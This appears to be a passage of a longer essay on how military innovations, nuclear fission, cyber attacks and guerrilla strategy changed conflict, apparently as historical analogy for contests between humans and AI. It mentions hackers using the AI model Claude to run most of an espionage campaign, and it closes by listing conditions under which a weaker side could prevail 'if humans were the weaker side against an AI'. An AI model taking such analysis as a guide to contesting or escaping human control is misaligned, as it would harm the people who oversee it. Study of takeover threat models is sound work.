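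Civilian intervention explains more about British air defence. Air Marshal Hugh Trenchard had built the Royal Air Force around bombers and opposed buying fighters even after he retired. Thomas Inskip, the minister who allocated defence money from 1936, bought more fighters than the air force had asked for, partly because they were cheaper. Fighters also have to find the bombers, so Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who had long argued for fighters, built a network of observers and control rooms to direct them. Radar, developed by government-funded scientists, then gave the network much earlier warning. The fighters Inskip bought would have achieved far less without the network.

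In France, civilian intervention pushed the army towards caution rather than invention. Ng's *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"* recounts how France won the First World War with terrible loss of life and then lost its American and British allies. Posen can explain why such a country chose to defend itself and wait for help. The political scientist Elizabeth Kier adds the army's culture to the explanation. In 1928 politicians cut conscripts' service to one year, and French officers believed that men with so little training could fight only slow, carefully prepared battles.

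American aircraft carriers are Murray's best case. Officers at the Naval War College used war games to work out how carriers would fight before the navy had one in operation. Politicians gave the navy little money for most of this period, but a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for trained aviators, which helped in the way Rosen describes. Pilots contributed as well. In the same year, a navy squadron that had developed its own method of dive-bombing surprised the fleet in a mock attack, even though the ships had been warned.

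The four explanations are more compatible than they appear. Fear of a rival can make an army want to change, and a senior officer can protect those trying to change it, but neither ensures that the new method will work. Honest testing comes closest to ensuring that. Murray contrasts the navy with the American army's air service, which also took its schools seriously but could not test most of its theories before the war. Its doctrine became dogma, and many people died as its crews learned the same lessons several times.

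### When a new idea makes an army worse

Most of this research is biased towards success. Grissom noticed that scholars counted a change as an innovation only if it made an army more effective. Rosen left out mistaken innovations and reported that he could find no clear American examples of them. A researcher who looks only at changes that worked cannot learn how often change fails.

Kuo's study of failed innovations, *Dangerous Changes* (2022), argues that military innovation is most likely to do harm when a country has taken on more commitments than it can pay for. Its armed forces then gamble on a new method that they hope will achieve more for less money, and they cut older units to fund it before they know whether it works. In war they find that the new method is not enough on its own, and by then they have lost much of their skill at the old one.

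Kuo's main example is British armour. Britain had invented the tank and was experimenting with a mechanised brigade by 1928, so its army was open to new ideas. It built armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help from infantry or artillery. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, these brigades faced German forces that combined all three, including 88 mm guns that could destroy British tanks at long range. The British had to return to older ways of coordinating tanks, infantry and artillery.

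Kuo's comparison shows that an army can innovate boldly and fight worse as a result. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the two armies in the desert also differed in their equipment, training and generals. The British chose a worse combination, but both armies reorganised around the tank, which rules out the simple explanation that Germany was open to new ideas and Britain was not.

### How fast opponents copy and counter

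A successful method soon attracts imitators. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes armies playing catch-up for millennia. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the speed of copying depends on how much an innovation costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are hard to copy on both counts, since a navy must pay for the ships and train pilots, deck crews and commanders to work together. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation. A critic in *Small Wars Journal* points out that an innovation's cost does not determine whether a country can still use it far from home, against an enemy able to keep that country's forces at a distance.

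The panzer division was hard to copy mainly because doing so required reorganisation. France and Britain already had the tanks in 1940, but they could not retrain their officers and signallers during a six-week campaign.

Small drones in Ukraine are easier to copy on both of Horowitz's measures, because they are cheap and a small unit can start using them without waiting for the rest of the army to change. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025), a Hoover Institution primer, cites the war as a case in which adaptation at the front produced important advantages. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers attached explosives to racing drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, and Russian troops soon did the same. Both sides then jammed the radio link between pilot and drone.

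In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, which leaves no radio link to jam. By 2025 Ukrainian units had fibre drones too, and both sides were hanging nets over supply roads to catch the drones. Each of these steps took months, while the German army took most of two decades to develop armoured warfare. The speed of the drone changes is a poor guide to how quickly an opponent could copy something that requires new factories or a new kind of officer.

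Some drone attacks take a long time to prepare. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took a year and a half to prepare. Like the forest route, the method lost much of its value once it had been used, because Russia could then search lorries and protect its aircraft.

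### What a new way of fighting demands

Many people saw that armoured warfare was possible. Murray thinks the battles of 1918 had already suggested almost every major military change of the next war. British writers described mechanised warfare in books that Guderian read, and the Soviet army was, in Citino's words, "obsessed" with tanks and aircraft. It was harder to tell which version of the idea would work, as the British found in the desert. A better mind might have helped most with that choice, since the American navy learned a good deal about carriers from war games before it had any. But a war game is only as accurate as its players' assumptions about how ships and aircraft will behave, and the navy had to check those at sea.

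Making the idea work took far more than insight. Germany needed radios, trained operators, ten panzer divisions and thousands of officers who had practised together for years. Ukraine's drone units needed much less, but they still needed a steady supply of parts and pilots.

All of this depended on cooperation. Seeckt could order his staffs to study a report, but he needed them to admit what had gone wrong in an exercise. Guderian had to win over Hitler and work around colleagues who doubted him. Once the fighting began, success depended on junior officers using their own judgement, which an army cannot secure by orders alone. The plan also depended on the Allies, who advanced into Belgium as the Germans had hoped. If the Allies had kept a strong reserve behind the Meuse, the same attack might be remembered as a reckless failure.

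The time opponents needed to respond varied enormously. Citino lists eight armies that Germany badly beat in their first encounter, and six of them, including the French, did not survive to try again. The Channel protected Britain, and the Soviet Union survived losing about four million men in 1941, so both had time to learn how to fight panzer divisions. They also had far greater resources to draw on once they had learned. Germany's way of fighting gave it a large advantage for about two years, but Germany had prepared for a war in central Europe and lacked the supplies and intelligence to fight a longer one across the world.

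## How scientific discoveries open new domains of conflict

A scientific discovery can introduce something into a conflict that no side had accounted for, including the side that eventually uses it. Every army that faced a panzer division already knew about tanks and radio, but at the start of December 1938 nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split in two.

A scientific discovery changes a conflict in four stages. Someone finds out that a thing is possible, engineers build a working device, and industry produces enough of it to matter. Finally, people need a theory of use, which is an account of what they can achieve with the new weapon and how. The stages can overlap. The United States began building factories for atomic bomb material before anyone had designed the bomb, and it dropped two bombs before it had much of a theory of use.

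### Finding fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons, which can enter a nucleus easily because they have no electric charge. Some of the nuclei split, but the group did not realise it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed it up. Almost five years passed before the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann worked out what the neutrons were doing. Segrè, one of the experimenters in Rome, recalls the episode in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989).

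The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained Hahn and Strassmann's result over the Christmas holidays. By March 1939, according to the chronology in AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, teams in Paris and New York had found that a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. If each split causes two more, about 80 doublings will split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. With fast neutrons this takes around a millionth of a second, so much of the energy is released before the metal blows apart.

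Natural uranium will not explode like this because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Only 0.7 per cent is the lighter uranium-235. Early in 1940 Frisch, by then a refugee in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can keep a chain reaction going, but had not put any numbers into it. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, reports that they arrived at about 600 grams. The modern figure is 46 kilograms, nearly 80 times as much, but still light enough for an aircraft to carry.

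In their March 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Peierls told the British government that an atomic bomb would be "practically irresistible". They wrote that earlier discussions seemed to have overlooked the possibility. They thought the Germans might be unaware of it, and asked for secrecy because a rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines".

Soviet physicists were already close to the same idea. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the same formula to calculate a critical mass of ten kilograms, but Germany invaded in June 1941 before they could publish. If Frisch had not asked his question, someone else would probably have asked it within a year or two.

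### Where the time and money went

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 came almost 80 months after the discovery of fission. The first 15 months led up to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Sixteen months later, in July 1941, a British committee code-named MAUD reported that a bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt approved full-scale factories 17 months after that. Building and running the factories, and designing the bombs, took the last 31 months. The central ideas took very little of this time. Meitner and Frisch explained fission within days, and Frisch and Peierls needed only a published formula and some rough estimates.

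The same two men were much worse at forecasting the industrial work. They thought separating the uranium might take several months at best. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238 and only about one per cent lighter, so a factory has to sort the atoms by weight. Gosling (2010) notes in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram.

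The Americans could not tell which large-scale method would work, so they pursued several at once. One plant forced uranium gas through barriers with millions of tiny holes per square inch, and another bent beams of uranium atoms with huge magnets. Reactors made plutonium, a new element that also fissions easily. Managers skipped the usual small trial plants, and many breakdowns followed. In November 1941 a scientific committee had estimated that separation would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the three separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1 billion.

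Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives estimated spending up to the end of 1945.

| | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium-235) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
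| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Los Alamos and the other research together took less than 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money. Los Alamos also had a small share of the staff. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that the project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944, with a couple of thousand at most in the group that included Los Alamos. Turnover was high, with about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving every month, so Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war.

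Even the design work had to wait for the factories to produce plutonium. Los Alamos planned a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor gave off so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would have started reacting too early and fizzled. Some physicists had suspected the problem, but they needed the samples to measure it. In July the laboratory dropped the design and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from every side. It tested an implosion bomb a year later.

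The Soviet Union shows how far a country can get when it receives ideas it did not have to develop itself. A spy's copy of the MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, but German troops were approaching the city, the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria suspected a trick, and nobody acted on the report. Meanwhile, a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He inferred from this that the Americans had a secret project, as The New York Review of Books recounts, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

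Stalin approved a small programme that autumn under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he instead presented its findings in seminars as promising suggestions. As late as May 1945, he and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people.

After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. His scientists already had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and they copied it. They still needed four years, longer than the Americans had taken from Roosevelt's approval to Hiroshima, though they did not spend most of that time working out how a bomb worked. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that more than 600,000 people were working on the programme by 1951, about half of them prospecting for uranium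 or mining it. The war had devastated the country, so the four years are not a reliable measure of how long production takes.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and Japan surrendered five days after the second attack. The Soviet Union had declared war on Japan between the two attacks, and historians still argue about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration did more to persuade Japan's leaders to surrender.

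The Americans then got surprisingly little from being the only country with the bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented their plan for an international authority to control atomic energy, under which the United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls came into force. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and insisted on keeping its veto at the United Nations. Gosling says neither side "budged an inch" in six months of debate. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The Americans moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted until the following May. The Western allies defeated it by flying in food and coal.

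One reason is that the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. Another is that few people would have believed a threat to destroy Moscow over access roads to Berlin, especially while the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in reply. Stalin also took care not to look frightened. The Independent's review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) reports that Stalin was determined not to let the Americans bully him with nuclear threats. Holloway argues that the American monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared seeming weak.

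The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 may have deterred Soviet actions such as shooting down the aircraft supplying Berlin. It also let the United States send most of its soldiers home while still promising to protect western Europe. A more ruthless government might have gained more from it. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons. American leaders chose not to, so these four years are weak evidence about what a monopolist willing to do almost anything could achieve.

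American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for the government, had correctly predicted a lead of three or four years. But by the CIA's own account, its analysts in 1946 expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and further study moved their estimate towards 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American monitors detected the test, and President Truman announced it on 23 September (Burr 2009).

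### A theory for a weapon that already existed

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable consequences. Frisch and Peierls had the basic idea in 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb. They saw that no shelter would protect a city and concluded that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten to use a similar one. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie concluded in *The Absolute Weapon* that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them.

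This left the difficult question of which weapons would deter an attack. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute funded largely by the US Air Force, studied where to base American bombers and found that a surprise attack could destroy many of them on the ground. If two countries have 100 bombers each, and whoever strikes first destroys 95 of the other's, each has a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if both would prefer peace. If they spread out and protect their bombers so that 60 would survive, striking first gains much less. A country therefore needs weapons that can survive an attack, and buying more bombers for the same exposed airfields may not make it safer.

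By 1960, some 15 years after Hiroshima, Wohlstetter, Schelling and others had worked out most of this theory. They needed little equipment, though RAND's analysts did need secret information about aircraft and bases. The problem also kept changing as both sides built hydrogen bombs and missiles, and nobody could test the theory. It predicts that nuclear powers won't fight a nuclear war with each other, and none have, but that could also be due to luck.

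### Cyberspace

The Manhattan Project abandoned the centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium gas by weight, after prototypes vibrated so badly that parts kept failing. Later engineers solved the problem, and by 2009 Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges at a plant near Natanz. These became the target of Stuxnet, the best-known attack in a very different domain, cyberspace.

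Armed forces use the word "domain" for a setting in which they operate, such as land, sea or air. Nuclear weapons changed what could happen in existing domains, whereas cyberspace, which consists of computer networks and the machines connected to them, is a new domain that people built for other purposes. No single discovery opened it, but each attack usually starts from a small one, such as finding a flaw in a program that the program's owner doesn't know about. The resulting weapon is code, which costs almost nothing to copy. The owner can remove the flaw after learning of it, but no government can change the physics that makes nuclear weapons possible.

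Because hacking was cheap, conflict in cyberspace began long before military doctrine covered it. In 1986 a West German hacker was breaking into American military computers and selling what he found to the KGB. The United States set up a Cyber Command in 2009, and its defence department's 2011 strategy treated cyberspace as an operational domain. NATO recognised it as a domain in 2016, two years after declaring that a cyber attack could trigger the alliance's promise of collective defence. Recognition gave cyber forces commanders, budgets and a place in war plans.

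In 2010, security researchers found Stuxnet, a program used as a weapon against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges so that they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Analysts estimate that it disabled about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists and researchers have attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium.

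### Has hacking changed the nature of conflict?

Many people took Stuxnet as proof of a revolution, since a computer program had done physical damage that would otherwise have required bombs or saboteurs. In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013), Lucas Kello argues more broadly that states and private groups can now do serious economic and social harm without violence, and that strategists who look only for war will miss this harm. His examples include the 2007 cyberattacks that disrupted Estonia's banks, media and government websites.

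The political scientist Thomas Rid answers in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that war must be violent, be a means to an end and have a political purpose. He finds that no known cyber attack meets all three conditions. The attacks on Estonia, for example, killed nobody. He classes them all as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are much older than computers. He is persuasive about the word "war". But a contest can change a great deal without meeting that definition, so Rid and Kello disagree less about the facts than they first appear to.

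Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) more directly challenges the idea that cyber weapons have revolutionised war. If they had, they should favour the weak, attacking should be easier than defending, and anonymity should undermine deterrence. Lindsay uses Stuxnet to argue the opposite on all three points. The attackers needed detailed intelligence about one plant, long preparation and the resources of a powerful state, and they achieved only a modest delay. He also thinks they chose a covert method to avoid open war, so deterrence was still working. But one case cannot prove a general rule, and Stuxnet was unusually ambitious. Criminals who lock a hospital's files for ransom need much less intelligence and preparation, and far fewer resources.

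Events since the start of 2025 support parts of both views. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz, the plant that Stuxnet had attacked. During that war, hackers whom many analysts link to Israel destroyed about $90 million held at an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange, but aircraft and missiles did most of the damage to Iran's armed forces and nuclear sites. In December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but the electricity stayed on. Parts of Caracas lost power in January 2026 during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, and President Trump hinted that American technical skill was responsible. American forces were also bombing the city, so outsiders cannot easily tell what hacking contributed. In all these cases, cyber attacks either assisted conventional force or achieved much less than conventional force could, as Lindsay would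 expect.

Kello could cite the cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025, which stopped production for about five weeks. A British monitoring body estimated that it cost the economy £1.9 billion. The attack involved no physical force, and the attackers appear to have been criminals rather than a state.

Lindsay's argument that attacks need scarce expertise is also getting weaker. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. They broke into only a few, and some of the passwords Claude reported did not work. Rid would still call this espionage. But if software can do most of a skilled hacker's work, one team can attack many more targets, and Lindsay's evidence from 2010 does not show how well defenders would cope.

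### Which stages better thinking could shorten

A better mind could have saved the most time in the discovery of fission. Fermi's group produced fission in 1934 without recognising it, and Noddack made a testable suggestion about the results. A physicist who took it seriously might have brought the discovery forward by four years, to a time when Germany had barely begun to rearm. After 1938 a better mind could have saved much less time, because capable physicists in several countries were already working on the same problems.

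Thinking alone could have contributed less to building a working device, because Los Alamos needed real plutonium to discover that its first design would fail. It could have helped people choose a better way to enrich uranium. The Uranium Committee, which advised the American government, considered a method called thermal diffusion in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing. In June 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered a thermal diffusion plant. It cost only $16 million and started work nine months later, and its slightly enriched uranium helped the larger plants. A cleverer planner might have built it earlier and saved some months, but would still have needed the ore, the factories and tens of thousands of builders.

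He would have needed cooperation too, though less than the size of the project suggests. Groves needed the backing of the President and of companies such as DuPont, which built the Hanford plant. But as Gosling points out, secrecy let the project's leaders avoid most ordinary politics, and many workers learned what they had been making from the radio reports about Hiroshima. Those workers could not have refused to help build a weapon, because they didn't know they were building one.

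In cyberspace, finding a flaw and writing the code make up much more of the work, and production is almost free, so better thinking could speed up most of the process. Attackers would still need time to learn how a particular target works and to wait for a way in. Defenders can respond much faster than the Soviet Union could. A software company may fix a flaw within days of learning about it, although its customers may take months to install the fix. Attacks can also go unnoticed for a long time, as Stuxnet had been operating for at least a year before outsiders found it.

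Working out a theory of how to use a new weapon also takes mostly thought, and 15 years was a long time to take for nuclear weapons. A brilliant strategist might have seen in 1946 that exposed bomber bases were a danger. But for deterrence to work, he would also have had to convince his own air force, and the leaders in Moscow would have had to understand the threat and believe it.

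## How weaker sides win by refusing the stronger side's kind of war

A side that cannot afford panzer divisions or atomic bombs can still change the rules by refusing battles where those weapons count. In guerrilla war, small groups attack where the enemy is weak and disappear before its main force arrives. They leave the army no fixed position to attack, and its soldiers often can't tell fighters from farmers. Guerrillas also change what counts as winning. The army expects to win by destroying their forces, while the guerrillas try to last until the army's government gives up.

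An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a great power values a province at 10 and loses 2 for each year of war. It should fight only if it expects to win within five years. The guerrillas lose 8 a year, four times as much, but they value the province at 100, so the war is worth fighting for them if they expect to win within twelve and a half years. Their higher stakes help them only if they can avoid being destroyed in one big battle in the first year.

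### Mao's three phases

Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese communists, set out the best-known plan for such a war in his 1938 lectures *On Protracted War*, when Japan occupied much of China. He expected three phases. At first the invader advances, and the weaker side gives up land to gain time. Then comes a long stalemate, in which guerrillas wear down an invader who has to guard everything he has taken. Finally the weaker side attacks and wins conventional battles with the regular army it has been building up, since Mao did not expect guerrillas to win the war by themselves.

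In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack explains that in the middle phase of the war, the invader's scattered garrisons are easy to attack, but gathering them together leaves other areas unguarded. The invader can solve this by sending more troops, but that makes the war more expensive at home.

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people to feed and inform them. They also leave their own families and farms within the enemy's reach, so they depend on the enemy's restraint. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) gives the example of the Boers, Dutch-speaking settlers who fought Britain in South Africa. Their commanders nearly surrendered in 1900 but chose guerrilla war instead, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. Britain won the war after putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and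 children died.

### Vietnam

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. After the communist-led Vietminh took up arms in 1946, nearly 200,000 troops could not hold it. In 1954 the Vietminh destroyed a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in a pitched battle, as in the last phase of Mao's strategy. According to Mack, only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina were involved, but the defeat left the French government politically unable to continue the war.

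When American combat troops arrived in 1965, Vietnam was split between a communist North and an American-backed South. The United States and its allies had an advantage of about 53 to 1 by Arreguín-Toft's measure, which multiplies population by the size of the armed forces. He halves the stronger side's total because it has commitments elsewhere. He divides the American war into four overlapping contests.

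| American method | Opponents' method | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing the North to break its will | Fighter aircraft and missiles | North Vietnam |
| Attacking regular units | Pitched battles | United States |
| Searching for guerrilla units with heavy firepower | Guerrilla war | Guerrillas |
| Forced resettlement and killing guerrilla organisers | Guerrilla war | United States |

The North's commanders learned from their defeats in the pitched battles. They told units to get so close to the Americans that aircraft and artillery could not fire safely, and they put more effort into guerrilla war. They had separate forces for each way of fighting, so they could switch more easily than the American army, which had trained for a land war in Europe. American firepower also killed many villagers and turned others against the South's government. Small groups of US Marines who lived in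 villages and trained the villagers to defend themselves did better, but they needed years to secure an area.

In January 1968 the communists attacked towns and cities across the South in the Tet Offensive. They lost heavily and failed to hold the cities, but Americans had been told that the enemy was almost finished. President Johnson decided not to run for re-election, and Washington for the first time refused its generals a large troop increase, of about 200,000 men. Arreguín-Toft thinks American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. The North's leaders responded by fighting less and waiting for American voters to end the war.

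The last American combat troops left in 1973. Two years later the North conquered the South with a conventional army, including tanks. It had tried a similar offensive in 1972, but American air power helped stop it. The North could therefore win Mao's last phase only after it had outlasted the Americans. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, while Vietnam's government said in 1995 that 1.1 million communist fighters had died.

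### Why the side with less at stake may tire first

Mack argues that the Americans lost in Vietnam because of the kind of war they were in, and that better generals would not have solved the problem. The Vietnamese communists were fighting for survival, but they could not invade the United States. Even at the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were only about 0.25% of the American population. Voters and politicians could therefore ask why money should go to the war instead of other things, and whether its methods were moral. The guerrillas could win without destroying the American army if they kept inflicting losses until more Americans wanted to end the war than continue it.

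This also explains why France lost Algeria despite its success on the battlefield. French troops used torture to break the rebels' organisation in the capital in 1957, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. But the torture strengthened opposition to the war in France, which granted Algeria independence in 1962.

Dictatorships can hide casualties and silence protesters, and Mack accepted that this might help them keep fighting. But he thought their ruling elites would still quarrel over a long war. His test case was Portugal, then a dictatorship fighting rebels in three African colonies. Before his article appeared, Portuguese officers tired of those wars overthrew their government, and the colonies soon became independent.

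Mack also names cases that don't fit so easily. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, partly because it cared so much about controlling its neighbours. Settlers are another exception. They may lose their homes and political power if the guerrillas win, so they have no reason to give up early.

Arreguín-Toft objects that a country's strength is a poor guide to how much it cares about winning a war. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere, not a minor interest. He also points out that unequal stakes cannot explain why some unequal wars end in weeks and others last a decade, or why weaker sides now win more often than they used to. He argues that voters lose patience only if a war takes longer than they expected, which depends on how each side fights.

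### Two centuries of unequal wars

To test this, Arreguín-Toft lists 197 wars since 1800 in which the stronger side had at least five times the power of the weaker, by the measure he uses for Vietnam. He then classifies each side's strategy as direct or indirect. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its forces, while an indirect one aims to break its will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla war, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or bombing them for no military purpose.

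When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars, but when they used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63 per cent. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

The table shows his figures for opposite approaches alongside the weaker side's record, which comes from his later book and was reprinted in the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013).

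| Period | Wars of opposite approaches | Wars the weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 34.9% |
| From 1950 | 22.2% | 51.2% |

Both columns rise. Arreguín-Toft thinks this is because, after 1945, the great powers prepared for tank warfare while rebels in Algeria, Cuba and elsewhere copied Mao. But his figures show that this can explain only a small part of the rise in the weaker side's victories. If the chances of winning with each pairing of approaches had stayed at their long-run averages, the increase in opposite approaches would have raised the weaker side's share of victories by about 6 percentage points, but it rose by 39.

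The sample of wars fought with opposite approaches is also small, with only 22 marked in his appendix. The weaker side won 14 of those and about 35 of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, so most of its victories came without the mismatch that is supposed to explain them.

Arreguín-Toft argues that weaker sides win more often when one side fights directly and the other indirectly, but it is hard to give a whole war one label. His text classes Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, while his appendix lists it under the same approach. The appendix does the same with French Indochina, Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, so some of the most famous guerrilla victories count against his theory. When he counts each change of strategy within a war separately, the weaker side wins 78 per cent of the contests between opposite approaches. He also defines barbarism as indirect,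 but explains that it defeats guerrillas by destroying their ability to fight, which is supposed to be the mark of a direct approach.

Which side counts as the winner also depends on the end date chosen. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) presents Afghanistan as a war the United States won in a few months in 2002, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

### Mechanised armies and outside help

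In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) criticise Arreguín-Toft for mixing guerrilla wars with conventional ones, and for choosing an arbitrary threshold of power that may bias the sample. They also note that he does not control for other differences between the wars, such as terrain or type of government. A weaker side with thick forests and a friendly neighbour is more likely to choose guerrilla war, so some of the success he attributes to strategy may be due to these surroundings.

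Lyall and Wilson collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, all of them guerrilla wars. Great powers won 81 per cent of those before the First World War and 40 per cent of those after it. Lyall and Wilson attribute most of this decline to mechanisation. Armies used to take their food from the people around them, often brutally, and so learned who lived where and who hated whom. A mechanised army brings its fuel and food from far away and spends much of its time on large bases, so it knows less about whom to punish. When it punishes the wrong people, it creates recruits for the guerrillas.

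After 1917, the most mechanised armies had about a 50 per cent lower chance of winning than the least mechanised, with other factors held equal. The uncertainty range is wide, from 7 to 89 per cent. Foreign occupiers did worse than governments fighting at home. Mountains made no clear difference, though people often use them to explain guerrilla victories.

Outside help had an even larger estimated effect. Guerrillas who had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border cut the government's chance of winning by 87 per cent. The margin of error extends to a fall of 119 per cent, which is impossible, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Arreguín-Toft finds that strategy matters even without outside support, since weaker sides that had none were three times as likely to win when the two sides took opposite approaches.

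Lyall and Wilson admit they surely missed some insurgencies before 1900, especially ones where the government wiped out the rebels. Adding them would make the later decline look steeper, but it would not show that vehicles caused the decline, since nationalism and mass politics spread in the same period. How an army uses its vehicles also matters. Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, concludes that researchers should not judge an army's equipment without considering how the army operates.

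### When the stronger side changes the rules back

A stronger side can defeat guerrillas by taking away what they depend on. In the 19th century, Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns and vanished into beech forests, so the Russians cut down thousands of trees. They could then bring up heavy guns to destroy the mountain strongholds.

In Malaya, communist guerrillas rose against British rule in 1948. They had studied Mao, but nearly all their support came from the Chinese minority. From 1950 the British moved about half a million people, mostly Chinese, into guarded villages and controlled their food, which made it hard for them to feed the guerrillas. Britain also promised independence and granted it in 1957, which took away the guerrillas' best argument. The guerrillas had little foreign help, and the government declared the emergency over in 1960. Arreguín-Toft lists Malaya among the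 few wars in which concessions affected the result.

From 1983, Sri Lanka's government fought the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state. Arreguín-Toft, whose list stops in 1990, counts the war as a failure for the stronger side. By the early 2000s the Tigers governed much of the north and east and had their own navy. They now had territory to defend, so the army could force them into the kind of war they had once avoided. A senior Tiger commander defected in 2004, and the government's navy later sank ships bringing the Tigers weapons. The government enlarged its army, kept most journalists away from the front and ignored foreign calls for a ceasefire. It destroyed the Tigers in May 2009. A United Nations panel later reported that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months.

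The Sri Lankan government was fighting to keep its own country together, so it could not withdraw to a distant home. Mack's argument gives little reason to expect such a government to give up first.

### What the weaker side needs

The idea of guerrilla war is thousands of years old, and Mao published his version, so knowing the idea cannot explain who won. The Malayan communists had read the same plan as the Vietnamese. Judgement mattered more, especially about when to risk large battles. A cleverer commander might have made those decisions better, but he would still have needed food, weapons and people willing to die for the cause.

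Guerrillas also need more cooperation than a regular army does. Villagers have to hide them and keep quiet when threatened, and a neighbouring government may have to let them cross the border. Most unusually, guerrillas need people on the other side to decide the war is no longer worth fighting.

Weaker sides often have years to win this way, because armies are slow to give up the methods they trained for. The British took about two years to begin large-scale resettlement in Malaya. American commanders in Vietnam saw the Marines' village method work but never made it the main effort.

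A weaker side can therefore sometimes win by changing the contest, which would matter if humans were the weaker side against an AI. The cases suggest that its chances are best when:

- it has a refuge that the stronger side cannot reach or remove;
- enough people keep helping it, even under punishment;
- the stronger side can give up without risking its own survival;
- the costs of the war reach people who have the power to end it;
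- law, politics or conscience limits the force that the stronger side will use;
- the weaker side avoids large battles until it can win them.

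## How control of economic networks becomes a weapon

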